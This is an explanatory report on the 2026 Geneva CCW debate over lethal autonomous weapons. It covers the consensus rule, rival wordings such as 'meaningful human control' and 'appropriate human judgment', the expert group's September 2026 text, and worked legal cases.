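# Meaningful human control and accountability in the 2026 Geneva autonomous weapons debate

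## The conference, the weapons and the law of war

Once activated, an autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, while campaigners prefer "killer robots". Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty that bans or restricts particular kinds of arms. From 16 to 21 November 2026, the treaty's members met there for their Seventh Review Conference and argued over whether to write new law. Much of the argument concerns how much control a person must keep over an autonomous weapon and who is accountable when one kills unlawfully.

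### The convention and its consensus rule

States adopted the CCW on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. It covers weapons that cause soldiers needless suffering and weapons that strike civilians and soldiers alike. The convention itself contains little more than general provisions and a procedure for adding to it. The bans and restrictions are in separate protocols, and *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes five of them. Protocol I bans weapons designed to injure with fragments that X-rays cannot detect. Amended Protocol II restricts mines and booby traps, Protocol III forbids attacks on civilians with incendiary weapons, and Protocol V deals with unexploded munitions left behind by war. Protocol IV bans lasers designed to blind permanently. States adopted it in 1995, before anyone had used such a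 laser in war, so people who want a ban on some autonomous weapons can cite it as a precedent.

Any member may propose a further protocol at any time. A state that joins the CCW must accept at least two protocols but can choose which, so membership differs between protocols. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, updated in March 2025, lists 128 parties to the convention, 121 to Protocol I, 111 to the blinding-laser protocol and 99 to Protocol V. A protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that accepted it.

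The CCW's consensus rule lets a state that dislikes a proposed protocol block it, rather than just stay out of it. The chair declares a decision adopted, without a vote, if no delegation objects. A government can stay silent and let through a text it thinks poor, but a single formal objection stops the decision, even if the other 127 governments want it. A government may well have reasons to object to a treaty it never means to sign, since a rule that most of the world accepts can affect what its allies buy and how others judge its conduct.

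The consensus rule rests more on long practice than on any explicit provision of the treaty. The United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) contain no voting threshold; Rule 34 only requires the conference to take decisions in accordance with Article 8 of the convention. Under Article 8, states adopt a new protocol in the same way they adopted the convention itself, which was by consensus in 1980. The United Nations' *Final Document* (2001) of the Second Review Conference includes its president's statement that "no decisions have been taken by vote" in the CCW's history. A majority that wanted to start voting would first have to change this practice, and under the 2006 draft a change to the rules is itself a decision of the conference.

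Consensus also governs much smaller matters than treaties, so a determined delegation can badly disrupt a meeting. According to *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024), Russia would confirm the rules of procedure at the November 2024 annual meeting only if the others restricted the participation of observers, so the three-day meeting went ahead in "informal mode". Varella, who writes for a campaigning organisation, describes Russia as taking the conference hostage. The United Nations' *Final report* (2025) records that three regional groups told the secretariat in September 2025 that they could not find anyone to chair that year's annual meeting. A Ugandan ambassador eventually took the post, on the understanding that the meeting would last one day, take only administrative and procedural decisions and hold no general debate.

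States that want binding rules stay in the CCW chiefly because the main military powers are in it. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks on autonomous weapons, argued at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that the CCW lets states with different security outlooks and technical capabilities deal with one another directly, according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Governments dissatisfied with the CCW's restrictions on landmines negotiated a complete ban on anti-personnel mines elsewhere in 1997. They obtained a much stronger treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. The drawback of staying in the CCW is that any deal at the November meeting was likely to reflect a low common denominator, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*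 (2026).

### From the first talks to November 2026

The CCW's members took up the subject in 2013, when they instructed their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists such meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The Fifth Review Conference then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every member state, which first met in November 2017. By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles, which reaffirmed that the law of war applies to these weapons, but in 2021 it could not agree on any conclusions or recommendations. In November 2023 it received a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty or a voluntary text. Under in den Bosch, the group met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026, working from a draft known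 as the rolling text, and it adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Review Conference opened on 16 November and was due to close on Friday 20 November, but The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reported that evening that the talks were heading into overtime. The next day, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be legally binding.

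### What makes a weapon autonomous

The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions*, a short guide to military AI by the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further human intervention". People still design the weapon, load it and switch it on, and they usually decide where it will operate and for how long, but they do not choose the particular thing it hits. Instead, designers or operators give the weapon a target profile, which is a pattern of heat, shape, speed, sound or radio emission. The weapon attacks when its sensors register something that fits the profile. The person who activated it may therefore not know which object it will strike, when, or exactly where.

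A weapon can meet the definition without artificial intelligence in the current sense. The US Navy has used the Phalanx gun since 1980 to protect ships against missiles in the last seconds of their flight. In automatic mode, its radar detects an incoming object, a computer compares the object's speed and course with stored criteria, and the gun opens fire without a sailor's approval. Sailors can switch the system off, but a fast missile leaves them very little time to do anything else. Phalanx meets the definition, but few people object to it because it stays on its ship and fires at objects that behave like missiles.

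The Harpy, a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is much less constrained. A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area and dives onto a target. The Harpy's operators send it to an area where it searches for enemy radar signals, and when it detects one it dives on the source. The operators choose the area and the type of emission, but they may not know that the particular radar exists. Many other loitering munitions, including the same company's later Harop, can send video back to an operator who picks the target, so the term does not indicate whether a person or the weapon makes that choice.

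Drones that finish an attack alone are harder to classify. The American company Auterion supplies Ukraine with Skynode, a small computer for cheap attack drones. A pilot flies towards the target by video and marks a vehicle on the screen. The software then tracks that vehicle and steers the drone for the rest of the flight, even if jamming has cut the radio link. On a strict reading this is not an autonomous weapon, since a person identified and selected the vehicle and the machine only carried out the attack, much as a guided missile does. But if the software loses the vehicle behind some trees and fixes on another one, or if the pilot marks a stretch of road instead of an object, the machine is selecting the target, with very little change in the hardware. According to ABC News, activists report that drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few conflict zones, though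 not widely.

Three neighbouring technologies often get mixed up with autonomous weapons:

- A remotely piloted drone such as the American Reaper may take off, navigate and land by itself, but a crew watching its cameras chooses the target and releases the weapon. Automatic flight does not make a weapon autonomous in the sense of the Geneva talks.
- A landmine does strike without anyone choosing the victim, and Red Cross lawyers have for that reason called mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. The usual distinction is that a mine lies still and goes off at a simple trigger, such as weight or a tripwire, whereas the weapons under discussion search for a target, classify it and direct force at it. Mines also have treaties of their own.
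- A decision-support system is software that processes intelligence and proposes targets or actions to a person, who formally makes the decision. The ICRC treats it as a separate application with its own danger, that people rely too heavily on what the software proposes.

The line around decision-support systems is the weakest of the three because, on paper, such a system falls outside the definition even if an officer approves every proposal within seconds.

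### The rules for an attack

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to all weapons, including new ones. The rules on conducting attacks are mainly in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty separate from the CCW's own Protocol I. The United States has not ratified the 1977 treaty, but it accepts the core of the rules below as customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have joined.

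**Distinction** requires the parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A drone crew may destroy a truck carrying shells to an artillery battery, but not the same model of truck carrying bread to a village. Some objects, such as tanks, are military by nature, while others become targets through their use. For example, the ICRC says a technology company's infrastructure is presumed to be civilian, but loses its protection if an army uses it to contribute effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

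**Proportionality** prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. A commander who can kill a lone sniper only by bringing down an inhabited block of flats must hold fire. The rule sets no fixed ratio of civilian deaths to military advantage. The same expected number of deaths may be excessive when the target is one lorry and lawful when it is the headquarters directing an offensive. The assessment depends on what the commander could reasonably expect before the attack, regardless of the outcome.

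**Precautions in attack** are the steps that planners and commanders must take to spare civilians. Commanders and planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and timing that reduce the harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. For example, if a pilot is about to bomb a bridge and sees a school bus drive onto it, the pilot must break off if the harm to the children would be excessive, or wait if waiting is feasible.

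**Weapons reviews** take place well before any attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A ministry buying a munition that homes in on radar signals, for example, would have to ask whether the munition can tell an air-defence radar from the radar of a civilian airport. Each state conducts its own reviews, and no international body checks them or can demand to see the results. The United States carries them out as a matter of policy. A review can establish that a weapon cannot be used lawfully, or can be used lawfully only within certain limits. It cannot establish whether a particular future attack will be proportionate, because nobody yet knows who will be in the area.

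Human control becomes relevant at that limit. With the partial exception of the weapons review, these rules depend on the facts of a particular situation, such as what a truck is carrying, what destroying a bridge would gain that day, or whether a soldier has just raised his hands to surrender. Additional Protocol I places its duties of precaution on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack, which in 1977 could only mean people. Someone using an autonomous weapon still has to make these judgements, but in advance and for every strike the weapon might carry out before it lands, explodes or runs out of fuel.

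Suppose a commander sends a Harpy over a district at noon, knowing that the only radars there belong to an air-defence unit in open fields. At two o'clock the unit drives one of its radars into a hospital car park. The radar emits the same signal as before, so the munition dives at it. The target is still military, so the attack may satisfy the rule of distinction in the narrow sense. But the commander judged proportionality for a strike on an empty field, and no one has made a new judgement. Limiting the flight to twenty minutes would have made this far less likely, and a ship's crew using Phalanx on the open sea faces almost no such risk.

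The expert group had reached a similar practical conclusion by 2023. According to Digital Watch's summary of that year's report, states should limit such a weapon's types of target and the duration and scope of its operations. In 2019 the group had called human judgement essential to lawful use. Additional Protocol I does not specify how long before impact, or over how wide an area, a person may make that judgement. Russia opposes new restrictions, but it told the preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control is important for ensuring compliance with the law and that each state should decide for itself what form the control takes.

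## What "meaningful human control" means and how it differs from rival wordings

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British campaign group. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". The following month, Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared that promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, it would be "only a small technical step" from there to an aircraft that fires based on its own sensor data, and this would be legal as long as the controlling system properly assessed the rules of war.

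The promise and the note are compatible only if "human control" means very little. Somebody always decides where to send an autonomous weapon, what it should look for and when to switch it on. Article 36 argued that these decisions alone are not sufficient control, and it added the word "meaningful" so that they would not count. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) applied the word to a different problem, writing that control must be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer". Control is therefore not meaningful if a commander releases the weapon and leaves it to find its own targets, or if an operator is present throughout but merely goes along with the machine.

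The 2013 paper lists three minimum requirements for each "individual attack". The people who plan and carry out the attack need information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the likely effects of the weapon and why the system has proposed a specific object as a target. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action, so inaction does not count as consent. Those who assess the information and execute the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several target objects, but in Article 36's view control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need a timely assessment of the target, its surroundings and the expected harm.

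The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, noticed that people had soon begun to use the phrase without that qualification, and that they might mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions (selecting and attacking targets) or over individual attacks. A navy can have excellent control over a missile as a system, with secure software and a reliable off switch, while nobody on the ship knows what the missile is about to hit. When Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed in 2018 that the CCW negotiate a treaty to ensure meaningful human control, they specified the critical functions. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to CCW delegates, defines fully autonomous weapons as those that would select and engage targets without such control. Under that definition, banning fully autonomous weapons is the same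 as requiring meaningful human control, and the Phalanx gun could fall outside the ban if its crew controls it well enough.

Supporters of the phrase want it in a treaty because the existing law of war does not expressly require human control over each attack. Article 36 also expected that an explicit rule would stigmatise uncontrolled weapons and so discourage even states outside the treaty. The British government replied in 2013 that existing law was sufficient.

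### The American wording

The US Defense Department adopted its own rule, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, five months before the British paper. It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The revised version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, dated 25 January 2023, keeps that sentence.

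Most of the directive's requirements apply to the people who build, test and approve a weapon. Tests must give sufficient confidence that it will complete engagements within the time and area the commander intends, and will otherwise break off or ask the operator for more input. Its controls must be readily understandable to trained operators. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles by intercepting objects such as missiles are exempt from these approvals. At the moment of use, those who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must act "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, but no provision requires a person to approve a particular target.

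The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it "a flexible term" and says the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The primer adds that human judgement means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it.

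In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, imagines an air-to-air missile for a battle in which radio links do not work. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, which then switches on its seeker, finds a target with a computer vision algorithm and steers into it. Nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz thinks the two decisions before launch supply all the judgement that the directive requires. The directive does not use the expression "human in the loop", which usually means that a person selects each target, and Horowitz says its drafters left it out on purpose.

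According to Horowitz, the United States has consistently opposed "meaningful human control" because the phrase implies a degree of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not meet, let alone unguided ones. An artillery crew cannot supervise a shell in flight, and few would support a rule that outlawed artillery. But Article 36's three requirements do not include continuous supervision. A crew shelling an enemy battery that a scout has located knows what it is attacking and why, and it starts the attack itself. The imagined missile, by contrast, finds its target after the last human decision. Washington also has a practical reason for its preference. The US military is preparing for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and a rule that required a live link to an operator would rule out many of the weapons it wants for that war.

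Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the 2023 revision for missing an opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version, and that revision may since have been replaced. The Congressional Research Service still listed it as the latest in March 2026, but on 5 June the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to issue an update within 90 days, a deadline that fell in early September. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked the defence secretary how he would reduce the risks if the update limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The order is meant to speed up the adoption of military AI, but it also requires AI systems to be "controllable", and its definition of controllability, the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, would exclude Horowitz's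 missile if read literally.

### The formula in the Geneva draft

Other governments have looked for wording between these two. UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* reports that Britain's 2022 policy describes weapons as unacceptable if they identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Nine years earlier, Lord Astor had used the word "control". Eleven European states, including France, Germany and Italy, sent the 2025 expert group a paper on the "human element", an even looser term. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists that paper along with draft articles by the United States, Britain and nine allies. According to their title, the draft articles base their prohibitions and other measures on international humanitarian law.

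The November 2024 version of the rolling text called for "context-appropriate human control and judgement", and by 2025 the chair was using the reverse order, "judgement and control". The wording reads like a compromise, since "judgement" is the Americans' term, "control" is the campaigners', and "context-appropriate" is close to the British adjective. The text placed the duty on states and applied it throughout a weapon's life.

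Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the ‘rolling text’*, a briefing note for delegates, describes the draft as having two tiers, a duty to ensure human control and a linked prohibition. To meet the duty, states would limit the types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of an operation. The draft also contained provisions on predictability, on tracing and explaining what a system does, and on preventing changes to the system without human control. One clause would have restricted targets to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships.

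The campaigners were fairly content with this. Article 36 thought the draft was "moving in a positive direction" and reflected several core elements of meaningful control, though it did not contain the phrase. The group's main complaint about the control provisions was that they did not clearly require users to understand the system and its potential effects where it is used. The Pentagon's directive, which requires training and readable controls, was stricter on that point than the draft treaty language.

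"Context-appropriate" reassures governments that fear a fixed standard, and "control" reassures those that want a rule. This compromise shifts the dispute to who decides what a context requires. Russia would leave that decision to each state. The expert group settled its final wording in paragraph 36 of its September 2026 report.

### Reasons, understanding and practical limits

None of these wordings explains what it means to control a machine that acts after its user has finished deciding. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered an answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person controls an action if the mechanism that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An action under hypnosis fails this test because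 the subject would carry it out regardless of any reasons against it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory from a single mind to systems of people and machines, and derived two conditions for meaningful human control.

The tracking condition requires the whole system to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people in the circumstances. If a reason against striking arises, the system's behaviour should change. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects, and can also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

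On this account, an operator's presence is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A gun that holds its fire whenever it receives an airliner's identification signal tracks one of its crew's reasons, even if nobody touches a switch. An operator who approves every shot without knowing how the software classifies objects does not satisfy tracing, though an engineer elsewhere might. This is a weakness if the account is to be used as law, because the person with the necessary understanding could be an engineer who left the project years before the attack. The tracking condition, by contrast, may be too demanding, since the reasons against a strike include expected civilian harm, which a weapon that recognises only the shape of its target cannot detect.

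The ICRC takes a firmer view of timing. One of its legal advisers, Emily Defina, writes in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control by the user during a specific attack. This contradicts the idea that good design and a responsible launch decision are always enough. Defina also summarises a report that the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published in June 2020, which divides control into measures that a military can actually take:

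- Controls on the weapon restrict its targets and tasks, how long and over what area it operates, and how large its effects are. They also include fail-safes and a means of switching it off.
- Controls on the environment keep the weapon to places where there are no civilians or civilian objects, or keep civilians away for the duration of the operation.
- Controls through human–machine interaction let the user supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary, and make its functioning predictable and transparent.

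The report calls for a combination of these. One kind can partly make up for another, so a weapon nobody can recall may still be under control if it flies for three minutes over open sea. This makes the scheme more useful to a planner than any of the diplomatic phrases, although it does not specify how much of each kind is enough.

### Three cases

Suppose a gun on a warship detects an incoming missile and will fire in four seconds unless the operator presses a stop button. The gun easily meets the American standard. A commander has authorised its use and an operator has switched it to automatic mode, which Horowitz counts as human judgement at both levels. The directive also exempts such defences from senior review. The gun meets the Geneva formula too, but for different reasons, because it fires only at missiles, for a few seconds, over a small patch of sea.

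Meaningful human control is harder to find here. In four seconds the operator can learn almost nothing about the object, and a veto is not a positive action, because the gun fires if the operator does nothing. If every interception is a separate attack, the gun fails Article 36's test. But the group's 2013 paper reports the argument that ship-mounted anti-missile systems are lawful because the operator understands the sensor and controls where and for how long it works. On that reading, the positive action is switching the gun to automatic mode, and the necessary information is the crew's knowledge of the surrounding sea and air. In either case, the veto adds very little control. A government that cites its stop button as proof of meaningful control is therefore relying on the wrong feature, even setting aside the experiments on people who have to intervene in a hurry.

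Suppose an army sends a loitering munition to hunt tanks for an hour over a desert that civilians left long ago. The munition recognises tanks by their shape and heat, dives on the first one it finds and cannot receive a recall order. The American wording permits this if the munition has passed its tests and two rounds of senior review, and the commander authorises the flight with appropriate care. The Geneva draft would probably permit it too, because a tank is a military objective by nature, the limits on time and area are of the kind the draft lists, and one munition can hit only one target.

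Article 36's requirements give no clear answer. The commander starts the attack by launching the munition and can be accountable for it, but has no information at launch about why the system has proposed a specific object, because it has not yet found one. On a strict reading, the commander has only set the parameters of a mission, which the 2013 paper calls insufficient. On a more lenient one, knowing the target profile and the terrain is enough in an empty desert. The lenient reading becomes harder to defend if the army launches thirty munitions, since they may carry out thirty attacks in different places, or if the crew of one tank climbs out to surrender forty minutes into the flight. Under the tracking condition, the desert helps because few reasons against striking are likely to arise there, so even crude software will usually behave as its commander would want, but it cannot respond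 to the crew's surrender.

The wordings give different results if the same munition flies for an hour over a town. Its targets are still tanks, so it still meets a restriction to military objectives by nature, but the expected harm to civilians changes from street to street. A tank on an empty football pitch and a tank against the wall of a maternity ward fit the same target profile, and the munition attacks whichever it detects first. This use clearly lacks meaningful human control, because a person must make a timely check of the target and its surroundings for each possible strike. It also fails the tracking condition. To comply, the army would have to add a video link and have an operator choose the tank, and the munition would then no longer be an autonomous weapon.

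The Geneva formula points the same way but less firmly. The word "context-appropriate" requires tighter control over a town than over a desert, and the formula lists which limits to tighten but not by how much. One state could therefore offer ten minutes over one district as context-appropriate, and another could reject even that. In the terms of the ICRC and SIPRI scheme, the army has lost its control over the environment and has no means of supervision, so it must rely on limits built into the weapon, and it cannot use limits on time or target type to find out who is behind the wall.

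The American wording imposes procedural checks. The directive requires commanders to use a weapon in line with its testing and approval, and substantially different intended surroundings can require a new senior review, so a commander could not send a munition approved for deserts into a town without further checks. But if officials approve it for towns, or the deputy defence secretary waives their review because of an urgent military need, no clause requires anyone to see the tank before the munition hits it. The law of proportionality still applies, and a careful commander might well refuse to launch. The commander would have to base that decision on an estimate of conditions in every street the munition could reach in an hour.

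### Is the phrase too vague to be law?

Critics object that "meaningful" is too vague to serve as a legal rule. Commanders have to know in advance what the law forbids, and a court can hardly convict someone because their control was not meaningful enough. A government could also declare its forces' existing practices meaningful, so the rule might restrain only states that were already careful.

Supporters can reply that the law of war already depends on similarly imprecise words, such as "excessive" in the rule of proportionality and "feasible" in the rule on precautions. Article 36 pointed out in its 2013 paper that proportionality has no fixed tipping point and that lawyers and governments interpret it differently. Individuals apply the rule by moral judgement, and the law develops as they argue over its terms and codify them further. The objection also applies to the alternatives, since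 requiring "appropriate" judgement gives a commander no more guidance than requiring "meaningful" control, and arguably less, given that US officials value "appropriate" for its flexibility.

The reply rebuts the claim that vague words can never be law, but the comparison slightly understates how vague "meaningful" is. The proportionality rule specifies the two things to weigh, civilian harm and military advantage. The CCW's own Protocol III defines "feasible" precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in all the circumstances at the time. Military manuals and court judgments have also interpreted both terms for decades. "Meaningful human control" does not by itself specify whether people must control the weapon or the attack. Drafting can fill that gap, and Article 36 had already filled part of it in 2013 by specifying individual attacks and listing what people need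 in order to control them.

The United States may soon do the same with its own phrase. The Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the annual defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the term has lacked a clear definition and that the draft tries to elaborate on it. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or terminate its action, fail-safes would have to allow manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. If Congress passes those provisions, American law will require more control after launch than the government's explanations of "judgment" have so far.

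## What the September 2026 text says about human control

Like the Senate committee, the expert group in Geneva had to explain what its term, "judgement and control", requires people to be able to do with a weapon. Its explanation is in the final report it adopted on 4 September 2026, which UNODA (2026) lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report sets out elements for a possible instrument and recommends that the November conference consider and endorse them. The elements themselves are not binding. Some restate existing law, and others are closer to advice.

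The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft of 18 December 2025, is a useful baseline for comparison. Robert in den Bosch, the group's chair, issued a new version on 5 June 2026, put it into a draft report on 7 July, and circulated further suggestions on 11 August. On 31 August, Brazil, speaking for 39 parties, told the group that the July draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, but the United States, Russia, Turkey and others still wanted changes. A revised report followed on 3 September, one day before the session ended.

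The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is a series of transcripts of that last week. They are not official records and were made by speech-recognition software, which makes mistakes. For example, the United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting a week later has in den Bosch describing a requirement of "controlling human judgment", when he almost certainly said "control and human judgement".

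The paragraph numbers are also confusing, because in den Bosch split some paragraphs and deleted others. In the July draft, paragraph 36 contained both the requirement of control and four measures for meeting it, (a) to (d). The final report keeps the measures in paragraph 36 and has legal reviews in paragraph 37, but it moves the clause on changes to a weapon's mission from 36(c) to 36(d).

### Which weapons the text covers

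Paragraph 25 describes the weapons in question. The December version covered weapons and components "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. The final version uses the words "is capable of". A few hours before the group adopted the report, in den Bosch stated for the record that the group had understood these words to apply to everything after them in the paragraph, including how the system engages a target, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September. The weapon's design purpose and primary function do not matter under this reading, and in den Bosch added that the group had considered proposals based on those criteria and had not adopted them.

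On the chair's reading, paragraph 25 covers a reconnaissance drone with a small warhead if it has a secondary mode in which it finds and attacks vehicles by itself. If design purpose counted, the company selling the drone could say that it sells a reconnaissance aircraft. The chair's reading also covers the Phalanx gun, but that has no immediate consequence. As Pakistan's delegate said on 31 August, paragraph 25 only sets the scope, and the prohibitions and restrictions are elsewhere.

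Russia and the United States also wanted lethality in the description. Russia proposed to cover only systems that engage a target "causing death to a person", because the group's mandate concerns lethal weapons and a strike on empty infrastructure kills nobody. France answered that the law of war does not define lethality. The December text had already kept a weapon within the description even if a particular use only damages objects or causes injury. In den Bosch's reading also keeps a weapon that can kill within the description when it is used against an unmanned radar.

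By August, sub-paragraph (a) contained an exclusion that was not in the December text. A system falls outside the description when the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out an attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". Under the preceding sentence of the sub-paragraph, a system stays within the description if people have determined only a set of potential targets or their characteristics.

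Suppose a scout sees six tanks halted in an orchard, and an officer launches a salvo of munitions at them. The exclusion applies because the officer chose the group, even though the munitions determine which of them hits which tank. If the officer instead programs the munitions to attack any tank they find in the valley, the text covers the munitions because they select the targets.

The ICRC feared that "group of targets" could mean a whole class, such as tanks in general, and proposed "group of specific targets" instead. Russia rejected that word order. Pakistan objected that soldiers usually define groups by their characteristics, so the exclusion could remove most of the weapons that the text's previous sentence covered, including a munition sent to hunt one category of object over a wide area for a long time. It asked the group to record that a group of targets defined only by characteristics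 does not fall under the exclusion. In den Bosch came close to this in his statement of 4 September, when he said that a specific group is one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation, and that a class within which the system decides what to attack remains covered.

Only Turkey spoke after him, and it addressed other paragraphs. Nobody at that meeting contradicted the reading, but it is an oral explanation, and a government that prefers a looser reading could say that it agreed to the paragraph but not to his explanation. The reading also creates a difficulty, because capability is a property of a weapon, while the exclusion depends on how somebody uses the weapon in a particular attack. A loitering munition with both a video link and an autonomous mode is capable of choosing targets on every flight, yet it seems to fall outside the description whenever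 an operator picks the target on the screen.

The tanks in the orchard may also drive off and join another column before the munitions arrive. The officer has still determined the group, but the munitions must now identify which tanks belong to it, perhaps by shape alone. In a University of Exeter working paper, Sari (2026) argues that target selection in military doctrine is a staged narrowing of a pool of candidates, and that a definition should depend on how the operator and system divide this work. That seems a better test for the orchard case than asking who "determined" the group, because it would account for how much narrowing remains after launch.

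### The prohibitions

The July draft had four prohibitions, in paragraphs 31 to 34, and their substance goes back to December. One bars the use of autonomous weapons that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or for some other reason cannot be used lawfully. Another bars using autonomous weapons to attack civilians or civilian objects. Both rules already apply to other weapons, such as rifles and bombs.

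Paragraph 32 is more specific to autonomy. In the December wording, it prohibits the use of these weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as the law of war requires "in the circumstances of their use". An attacker must be able to both anticipate the effects and limit them. An officer may know that a munition will dive on the first radar it detects, but be unable to keep it away from a civilian airport. Another may be able to confine a munition to one square kilometre, but not know how its software classifies a combine harvester. Paragraph 32 would prohibit either attack if the officer therefore could not comply with the law.

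Because it refers to circumstances, the paragraph bans uses of weapons rather than types of weapon. It would probably allow an attacker to use the tank-hunting munition in an empty desert but not over a town. It is less clear about how confident the attacker must be. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate said on 1 September that the legal test is what effects people can expect from a weapon in normal use, and that the law does not require perfect prediction. Canada suggested inserting "reasonably" in a related passage on anticipated effects.

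The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls paragraph 32 essential and describes it as a way to put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice. Additional Protocol I already prohibits attacks whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Paragraph 32 mainly adds the word "anticipated", which matters more for a machine that picks its own targets than for an artillery shell. The ICRC also wanted a ban on weapons that target people, but neither the December text nor the July draft contained one.

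In den Bosch deleted the fourth prohibition on 3 September. The GGE on LAWS had provisionally agreed in December that states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the law of war, except for a minimum number kept for training and for developing countermeasures. According to the United Nations transcript of 3 September, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already have. He left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia would have liked the text to address transfers.

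This deletion was probably the largest single loss of the final week. The remaining prohibitions concern use, so a state could build an autonomous weapon that no army can lawfully fire, and sell it abroad, without breaching any of them. It might still violate other law, such as the arms transfer rules that bind it. The deletion is also an odd response to a dispute over one verb, since the group could have written that existing obligations on manufacture and transfer continue to apply.

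### "Control and human judgement"

The December text stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons within the law. By July, this sentence no longer included "context-appropriate", and a new one made clear that the requirement did not imply constant direct human control. Context moved to a separate passage on the factors people should consider, such as the operational situation and the characteristics and capabilities of the weapon as a whole. In August, Robert in den Bosch reversed the phrase to "control and human judgement", and the group adopted that order.

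In the old phrase "human" can apply to both nouns, but in the new one it applies only to "judgement". Israel had objected that, because the old phrase joined the two ideas, some readers would take it to require ongoing human control while the weapon operates. Britain argued that direct human action is only one of many ways armed forces control their weapons. In its view, the law requires a person to make the judgement, and measures of control then carry it out. Australia and Japan also supported the change.

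Norway said that "human judgement and control" was already a major concession, and Belgium recalled that many delegations had started from meaningful human control. Pakistan wanted the old word order because "control" on its own suggests that a machine could control itself. It said that people limit the area, set the target profile and keep the ability to switch the weapon off. Sri Lanka feared that commanders would become supervisors of a technical process, which would make it harder to hold them criminally liable. China also asked for the old wording, so the split was not simply between the large military powers and everyone else.

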